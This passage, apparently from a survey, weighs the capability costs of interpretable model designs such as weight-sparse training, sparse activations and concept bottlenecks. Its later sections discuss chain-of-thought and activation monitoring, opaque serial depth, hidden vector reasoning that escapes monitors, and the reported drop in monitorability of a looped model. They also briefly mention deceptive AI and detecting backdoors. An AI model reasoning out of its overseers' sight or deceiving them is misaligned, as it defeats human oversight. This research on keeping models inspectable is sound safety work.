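The models also contain one dense component, a table with a score for every pair of tokens. They add the row for the latest token directly to the final logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each entry has an obvious meaning, and the table lowers the loss.

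### Isolating a circuit and scoring its size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double closing quote. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

The search treats each neuron, each attention channel, and each channel that a block reads from or writes to as a separate node. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

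Each node gets a learned number $\tau_i$. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise the program fixes it at its average over the training text. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. The program then searches for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks, and a lower score is better.

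A circuit that passes this test is sufficient for the task. To check that it is also necessary, the team removed only the circuit's nodes from the full model, and performance collapsed.

### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one. In one of the sparse models, the circuit that matches the closing quote to the opening one has 12 nodes and nine edges.

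1. The embedding of the opening token, a bracket followed by a quote, writes to a few channels of the residual stream.

2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read those channels. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

3. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head attends to whichever earlier token contains the opening quote.

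4. The head copies the value to the last token, where its sign determines which closing quote gets the higher score.

Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The quote then gets 98% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are zero, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98.

The team tested the simplifying assumption of a constant query by fixing the query at one value across the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output, so the description is close but not exact. Only 41 edges connect the two neurons and the two attention channels to the rest of the model, and nine of those edges belong to this circuit, so a researcher might have found the mechanism from the weights alone.

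### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Part of this difference comes from measuring circuit size in edges, since nearly every neuron in a dense model's circuit has an edge to every channel in that circuit. A later replication that counted nodes instead still found smaller circuits in the sparse models in most cases.

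At a fixed model size, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. Training for longer lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

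The greatest obstacle is compute, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. GPUs get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so sparse models can't make good use of these units. The zeros also save little computation during training, because computing the gradient for a weight matrix still requires multiplying two dense matrices.

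Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency, though better software would narrow the gap. They consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way or to explain an existing one completely. Instead, they suggest building a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 (2020), to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger models. They also suggest training sparse models that cover only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

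### Bridges to an existing dense model

For the second plan, the sparse model has to correspond to the dense model that people actually use. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, one before each attention and MLP block. A bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. The sparse model and the bridges train together. Leaving out the coefficients, the loss is

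$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{NMSE}_i+\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\;y_i^{\text{dense}\to\text{sparse}}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\;y_i^{\text{sparse}\to\text{dense}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and $\mathrm{NMSE}_i$ is the normalised error of bridge $i$ in both directions. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the dense model's prediction $y$ with the prediction of a hybrid, which runs one model up to block $i$, applies the bridge, and then runs the remaining blocks of the other.

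The team tested the method on a four-layer dense model. In the bridged sparse model, one channel represented whether a quote was single or double. On a prompt with a double quote, they computed how that channel would change if the quote were single, sent the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

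The bridges connect the raw residual streams, but the interpretable channels come after RMSNorm, so the team had to rescale the bridge by the average ratio between the two streams' sizes. The results show that a change to one sparse channel maps to a meaningful change in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the quote type with the same circuit.

Sparse training may not be the only way to get sparse units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained dense matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse ones:

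$$W\approx AB, \qquad hW\approx\sum_i (h\cdot A_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

Each unit reads a few coordinates of the input and writes to a few coordinates of the output, and researchers can ablate each one separately. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of their data, and its circuits usually had fewer edges. Yan and colleagues applied it to single matrices in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small after some fine-tuning. This takes far less compute than training a sparse model. But many edges end at residual channels of an ordinary model, and those channels may not be interpretable, so even a circuit with few edges may be hard to understand.

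In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made only attention sparse. After further training, models of up to 7 billion parameters kept their original loss while using about 0.4% of their attention connections.

Deleting weights from a finished model is less promising. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a vision transformer this way. Circuits contained 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units in the dense model, and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned versions. The simpler circuits in OpenAI's models therefore probably come from training under the sparsity constraint rather than from the zero weights themselves.

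### Pruned circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and repeated the pruning on three language tasks. The sparse models' circuits were clearly smaller on two of the tasks and less consistently smaller on the third. They also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that the circuits misrepresented the models.

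One test used a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. There is no reason to expect the original model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from unrelated parts.

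Some nodes also changed function. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, the full model's attention head attended to the earlier name, while the pruned model's head attended equally to every token and relied on value channels that were active only at names.

Drori also pruned the same model 100 times with different random seeds on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, where two different circuits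 both preserve a model's performance on a task. Performance on that task alone can't show which circuit the model uses.

The final normalisation layer is partly responsible. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.4 in the direction of the correct answer, and the layer divides their total by a scale of 10, giving 0.4. If pruning keeps one node and the scale drops to 1, the normalised total is still 0.4, so a tenth of the mechanism appears sufficient. When Drori froze the scales at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Freezing made the circuits generalise better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so it doesn't fully fix the problem.

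These results may depend on Drori's choice to replace removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. A commenter on Drori's post proposed removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit can't depend on one convenient set of deletions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, under which a researcher could give an irrelevant node any value it normally takes without changing the result.

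### Explaining single weights over the whole training distribution

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study one MLP weight at a time, without pruning or choosing tasks. They ask whether a short rule can predict when that weight matters across the training text.

They first set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model looks at those places and writes a rule as a short Python function, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

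$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{rule}}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{removed}}-\mathrm{CE}_0}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 90%. A reverse test lets the weight work only where the rule does not apply. A weight passes if the rule recovers at least 75% of the effect, the reverse test recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

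| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample of text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures correspond to the easier test. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one does about six times better on the stricter test.

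In one neuron that responds to numbers, each of the nine nonzero input weights had its own rule, including separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Most rules in the study are this simple and look at one to three neighbouring tokens. A weight that depends on meaning or distant context would count as unexplained, so the true share of explainable weights may be higher. The share also varies by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

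Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they reach a majority only by counting parameters that are zero. The stricter test failed for 85% to 90% of the weights that have any effect. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Small circuits and complex behaviour

One could object that studying how a model matches quotes in Python teaches us little about the behaviour that people worry about. In a comment on leogao's forum post about the OpenAI paper (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

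The paper's examples support this objection. Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The four main components for closing strings have 41 edges to the rest of the model. The seven attention channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100. The six channels that count nested brackets have 283, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the last two circuits without already knowing the task. If three elementary tasks differ this much, a circuit for deception could easily be too large for a person to read.

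But a small circuit in a sparse model can reveal a weakness that dense models share. The bracket circuit detects nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore lose track of nesting in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. The team hopes to use sparse models to find more such weaknesses in dense ones.

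Researchers can also find circuits with few neurons in ordinary models. Arora and colleagues found one for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B that needed on the order of 100 neurons. Each neuron has around 12,000 weights, so the circuit has more than a million in total. Researchers therefore do not need sparse training to find out which neurons matter, but it lets them also follow how those neurons connect.

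The evidence so far supports using sparse training to study simple mechanisms completely. It doesn't yet show that complex behaviour would break down into readable parts, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply. OpenAI cautions in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that the findings don't guarantee success with more capable systems.

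### Sparse activations and mixtures of experts

Keeping the weights dense and making only the activations sparse is much more efficient than making the weights sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories and allowed only a fixed number of neurons per MLP block to be active at each token. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per block and uses eight at a time. A language model given descriptions of these neurons could predict when they would fire with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so the gain comes mainly from sparsity.

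The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across 35 models, the loss followed

$$\mathcal{L}\approx 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP block relative to the residual stream and $K$ the number of active neurons. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times the width. These models are also useful for testing other tools, because the correct features are known. A transcoder recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for an SAE.

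Mixture-of-experts models already have wide MLP layers that are mostly inactive. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) modified such a model to use ReLU in the experts and a router that tends to select experts that will have few active neurons. They trained this model, MoE-X, and several alternatives on chess games, where the board position provides a known set of concepts. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

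| Model | Loss | Match between neurons and board properties | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary mixture comes from ReLU, which alone raised the reconstruction score to 0.829. MoE-X's perplexity on web text was higher than the ordinary mixture's at the smaller size (19.4 against 18.4) and lower at the larger size (14.8 against 15.4). MoE-X was not clearly worse on this measure, but the models had at most 555 million active parameters.

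Some models may be easier to inspect even though they weren't designed for it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes on single neurons in 12 released models. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models matched concepts better than those in dense models, especially when the router used a small share of the experts. But they searched every expert for the best neuron, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to produce a good match. The routing itself may be hard to interpret, since *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the choice of expert is highly polysemantic.

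### Concept bottlenecks

Another approach is to give the model named concepts during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. The team used an automated system to label text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output matrix, the model has to rebuild its final vector from a set of named concepts $\hat k$, a set of unnamed ones $\hat u$ that it learns by itself, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The score of token $y$ is then an exact sum:

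$$\mathrm{logit}_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output vector for that token. Each concept has its own direction, so a user can also strengthen or suppress it.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens. Its concept module accounts for about 4% of its parameters. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data and design.

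In smaller matched models, Madsen and colleagues found that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and they conclude that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. This doesn't follow, because a fixed shift in the exponent can produce a small penalty that still grows. If the loss falls as a power of compute and the concept model's exponent is worse by 0.001, its relative disadvantage grows by about 0.7% with every thousandfold increase in compute.

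The measure of how much the concepts contribute also needs care, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 2 to a score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure is 87.5%, but the named concepts account for only a quarter of the total. The module also sits on top of an ordinary dense transformer, so an analyst can see that a concept raised a token's score but has to use patching or circuit tracing to find out which heads and neurons produced the concept.

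## Deciding what capability cost to accept

Whether a lab should accept a drop in benchmark scores like Steerling-8B's depends on what it gets in return. The effects of the changes described so far range from apparent improvements to a thousandfold increase in compute. The changes are hard to compare because researchers reported the drawbacks in different units and often did not measure the benefit.

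### Prices and benefits side by side

The table sorts the main changes by price. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss when the logarithm is natural.

| Price | Change | Result in the tests | Benefit to interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss in the tests run | Sandwich norm in place of pre-norm | Perplexity 9.8, compared with 10.1 | Inferred from smaller activations |
| No loss in the tests run | One gate per attention head | Perplexity 5.79, compared with 6.03 | Measured once for gates, with linear probes; otherwise inferred |
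| No loss in the tests run | Muon, single-gain RMSNorm and embedding projections | Perplexity 11.2, compared with 11.4; about 2% more training time | Inferred from lower kurtosis |
| No loss in the tests run | SoLU with an extra LayerNorm | Like changing the model's size by 5% or less | Measured: readable neurons rose from 35% to 60%, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model |
| Small | Removing LayerNorm after training | 0.014 to 0.067 nats | Measured: direct logit attribution became exact, attribution patching did not improve |
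| Small | Bilinear MLP in place of SwiGLU | About 6% more data at 30 million parameters, almost none at 500 million | Measured in small models |
| Moderate | Concept bottleneck | Average benchmark score up to about 10% lower, in models that also differ in other ways | Exact for the last step by construction; none shown for earlier layers |
| Moderate | Eight active neurons per MLP block | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss | Measured: descriptions predicted firing with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% |
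| Large | Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Measured: circuits about 16 times smaller |

Most of the changes with the lowest capability cost have no measured benefit to interpretability. Attention gates, sandwich norm and Muon were developed mainly to improve or stabilise training, so they were tested on loss and activation sizes. Gao and colleagues set out to make circuits readable, and their method has the highest capability cost in the table. SoLU has a measured interpretability gain and no measured capability loss, but its designers later stopped trusting the interpretability score they had used.

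If a change doesn't reduce capability, a lab can reasonably adopt it on the basis of inferred benefits, because it loses little if the inference is wrong. A change that greatly reduces capability needs much better evidence. Tests that find no reduction don't prove there is none, since an average loss can hide the disappearance of a rare skill. It helps to report a benchmark alongside the loss, as Heimersheim did for the first conversion of GPT-2 Small. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.05 nats, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, fell by 0.5%.

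### Converting a loss gap into compute

A gap of 0.025 nats sounds negligible, but developers spend a great deal of compute on improvements of that size. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to many training runs, gives a rough exchange rate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

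where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. If a lab always divides its compute $C$ between $N$ and $D$ in the best proportion, the rest of the loss falls as $C^{-0.1535}$. The exponent is $0.34\times0.28/(0.34+0.28)$.

On OpenWebText, Baroni and colleagues measured a loss of 2.4799 for the GPT-2 XL control and 2.5052 for the version without LayerNorm. To get back to 2.4799, the version without LayerNorm would need its training compute multiplied by

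$$\left(\frac{2.5052-1.69}{2.4799-1.69}\right)^{1/0.1535}\approx 1.23$$

This therefore requires about 23% more compute. The same calculation gives 38% for GPT-2 Small, 17% for Medium and 10% for Large, so these four models show no clear trend with size.

Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokeniser, so 1.69 may be the wrong constant here. The calculation also assumes that GPT-2 XL's training divided compute in the best proportion, which it probably didn't, and that a model without LayerNorm would improve with compute as fast as an ordinary one. An older law also gives 23%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied models much like GPT-2 and found the loss proportional to $C^{-0.050}$.

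The two laws disagree at larger scales. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.94. The same gap of 0.025 nats is about a tenth of the loss that further scaling could remove, and closing it would take 89% more compute, compared with 30% under Kaplan's law. A fixed gap in nats therefore takes more compute to close as models improve, and nobody has measured whether the gap from removing normalisation stays fixed.

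Improvements can be converted in the same way. In the table, sandwich norm gains 0.030 nats and a per-head gate gains 0.041, both more than GPT-2 XL lost. Gains from different models need not add up, but a team that adopts such changes may be able to accept a small loss elsewhere and still match its previous design. It would still fall behind its competitors, however, because they can adopt the same changes without accepting the loss.

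### Why quantisation already discourages massive activations

Labs have a commercial reason to get rid of extreme values. Storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits makes a model cheaper to train and run, but one huge value can use up most of the available precision. In the simplest 8-bit scheme, all the values in a vector share one step size,

$$\Delta=\frac{\max_k |x_k|}{127}$$

and the software rounds each value to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. The step is then about 20, and every value below 10 becomes zero. If the largest value were 2, the step would be 0.016, and a value of 0.2 would survive with an error of at most 4%.

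With a separate step for each token, massive activations spoil only the few tokens that have them, whereas outlier channels affect nearly every token.

Low-precision training also sets a hard upper limit on activation size. Some activations in Gemma 3 are too large for float16, and a common 8-bit floating-point format has a maximum of 448. Larger values overflow unless the software rescales them first.

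Engineers can solve the quantisation problem without helping interpretability, for example by rotating the vector before rounding it. In a model with 4,096 channels, a suitable rotation spreads a single value of 2,600 across all the channels, with about 41 in each, and shrinks the rounding step to about 0.3. But the rotated vector is as long as before, so it would still dominate an SAE's squared error. The commercial incentive helps researchers only when a lab prevents the large vector from forming, such as by using attention gates.

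### Arguments for paying

A lab chooses its architecture before pretraining and can change it only partly afterwards. Researchers have removed LayerNorm from finished models and turned SwiGLU layers into bilinear ones. Other properties are harder to add later. Switching to Muon after pretraining did little to reduce outliers, and pruning a finished vision model did not give it simpler circuits. The case for deciding before pretraining is therefore strong for the optimiser and weight sparsity, and weaker for normalisation and activation functions.

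Future oversight may depend on the model's internals. Labs currently rely heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to the network's activations. If such monitors become a main safeguard, an architectural component that makes activations harder to probe also weakens that safeguard, though Pachocki does not draw this conclusion.

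Anthropic's plans depend even more on the success of these tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That goal gives the company a reason to build models that suit its tools.

A lab that accepts a weaker or slower model to make it easier to interpret bears the whole disadvantage, while other labs can use what it learns and everyone gains if AI becomes safer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe the same difficulty for readable reasoning. Most leading developers seem to consider it important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that competitors will too. This is a reason for labs to agree on common rules, but only a weak reason for one lab to act alone.

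Supporters of inspectable designs differ on how much capability they would give up. Elhage and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the people who reverse-engineer these networks can also help design them, and suggested choosing the most analysable design among those with roughly equal performance. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, takes the stricter position that gains in capability must not reduce scrutability. Elhage and colleagues' position is enough to support every change in the table's top group, but only Winter's would support giving up a lot of capability.

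### Arguments against paying

Better interpretability tools can often remove the need for a more interpretable architecture. Delisle and Tan repaired their SAE rankings by handling one direction separately, and Arora and colleagues found small circuits in ordinary SwiGLU neurons after changing the attribution method. Such repairs also work on existing models, including those of other companies, whereas a new architecture helps only with future models. This argument is convincing for massive activations and outlier channels, where the repairs take little effort and mostly work, but it is less convincing where no repair is known. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues detected a backdoor from the weights without knowing its trigger, but their method needs bilinear layers and a replacement for softmax.

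There is little evidence at frontier scale. Published work on removing LayerNorm stops at 1.5 billion parameters, and work on bilinear language models stops at about a billion. SoLU was tested up to 50 billion, where its benefit was smallest. Gao and colleagues don't expect to pretrain frontier models with their method. A lab that changes its largest model now would be extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

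A design that looks more readable may have moved its complexity elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others, and Drori found that small circuits in sparse models could misrepresent how the full model worked. This objection is more serious than the loss of capability, because a lab that gives up capability and then checks only the part that became readable may trust the model more than it should.

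Researchers also disagree about how much safety interpretability can provide. Gao and colleagues, who favour the research, accept that reverse engineering has so far been less immediately useful than reading chains of thought. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability methods are unlikely to be highly reliable by themselves, so they belong alongside other safeguards. Pachocki compares the field to neuroscience, which finds small mechanisms in a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe.

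All three doubt that the research can provide near-certainty about what a model will do, but none considers it useless. A tool that catches some problems can still justify a few per cent of extra compute, but it is hard to see how it could justify a hundredfold increase.

### Readable reasoning as a precedent

Labs have already debated whether to restrict architecture for the sake of oversight, because some designs let a model reason without producing text. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. For longer reasoning, it has to write text and read it back, and a monitor can read that text too. Other designs pass hidden vectors from one step to the next, so the model can continue reasoning without writing it out.

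Google DeepMind's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest path through a model's computation graph that avoids every node people can read. In a 60-layer transformer, such a path can pass through at most 60 layers, however much text the model writes, because every written token is a readable node. If the model instead passed its final hidden vector to the next token, the path could run through all 60 layers again at every token, or 600,000 layers over 10,000 tokens.

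The measure depends on which nodes count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a node only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there. Later changes must not add new kinds of output or turn the tokens into a code for other data. Anyone who knows the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment can calculate the depth before training starts. The drawback is that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the text unreadable. Among open models, the depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

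Support for some restraint was broad in principle. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, all else being equal, until interpretability offers similar insight. The "all else being equal" condition leaves open how much capability developers should give up, which is what labs disagree about.

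OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested this norm. *The Information* reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

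Running a block of 20 layers three times gives the same depth as 60 separate layers, so looping by itself need not hide more reasoning than an ordinary deep model does. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for Astra, according to Davies and Bearman, but it is unclear whether looping contributed. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), which republished Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), summarises him as concluding that no evidence links the drop to looping. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less text.

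OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is evidence against treating architecture as irrelevant in general, though Raschka may still be right about Astra.

Hidden reasoning isn't always harder to monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in text with models that reason in vectors, and finds that whether monitoring gets worse depends on the task and the monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that a model that departs from ordinary token-by-token generation keeps most of the transparency benefits of a written chain of thought, but warns that future designs may not. These results are a reason to test each design rather than ban a category.

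The precedent of preserving readable reasoning applies only partly to normalisation, attention and activation functions. Labs already use readable reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a change of architecture could remove most of its value at once. Massive activations usually cause a correctable error in a tool whose safety value is less certain, so the case for restraint is weaker here. Inspectability is also harder to measure, because no formula predicts it before training. The first principal component's share of the variance or the kurtosis of the channels could serve as partial indicators, but a lab can measure them only in a trained model.

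Hidden depth matters for interpretability tools too. Ameisen and colleagues found in their tests that errors in a traced circuit grew from layer to layer. If the same happens in models with much longer hidden paths, those models would be harder to trace through activations as well as harder to monitor through text.

### Architecture in policies, laws and pacing proposals

Existing rules and proposals mostly call for labs to disclose their architecture, and seldom restrict it. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and the reasons for their main design choices, but not to use an architecture that others can inspect. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that under the EU's code of practice, reporting monitorability means filing with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

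Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to give qualified outsiders a model's raw chains of thought and the relevant details of its base architecture, so they can check whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. Auditors would need many of the same details to choose interpretability tools, since they have to know where normalisation is applied and whether attention heads have gates.

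According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would generally seek to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but sees a high risk of leaks. Companies want to keep designs secret when those designs give them an advantage, so voluntary disclosure will probably be least complete for the newest designs.

A commenter on the forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues for a stricter approach, in which labs commit to limits on architecture as well as to monitorability tests, partly because this would give interpretability research more time. Neuralese is reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Tomek Korbak is more hesitant in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. He says that most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs, and that the clearly good steps are to develop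 measures of monitorability and use them in training and deployment decisions.

Disclosing a drawback doesn't ensure that a developer will hold the model back. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's reduced monitorability, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway. There seem to be no rules about normalisation layers, attention gates or optimisers.

Proposals to pace AI development could change how much capability developers give up by choosing an inspectable design. OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a measure for pacing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and asks every leading lab to publish how perplexity and this ability are related in its own models.

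Suppose labs agreed not to train models below a certain perplexity, and one lab's inspectable design needed 23% more compute to reach it. That lab would spend more, but its competitors could not build a better model. If the labs limited training compute instead, the inspectable model would be weaker than its competitors. Supporters of inspectable architectures therefore have a reason to prefer limits on measured capability to limits on compute.

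### Comparing the options

The easiest option is to adopt only the changes that have not reduced capability in tests so far. A team would use sandwich norm or output-only normalisation, add a gate to each attention head and let researchers record the gate values. This might improve interpretability only a little, because most of the benefit has been inferred rather than measured. The team could replace much of the guesswork by training a few small matched models with and without these changes and running the same interpretability tools on all of them. This would take very little compute compared with training a frontier model.

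A lab that converts a finished model can measure how much capability is lost before deciding whether to use the converted version. For LayerNorm removal, the number of fine-tuning steps grew more slowly than model size, from 300 for GPT-2 Small to 800 for GPT-2 XL. Draye and colleagues sparsified attention in models of up to 7 billion parameters without raising the loss. If the lab deploys the converted model, its product will have any extra loss the conversion caused. If it uses the converted model only for research, it has to repeat important findings on the original.

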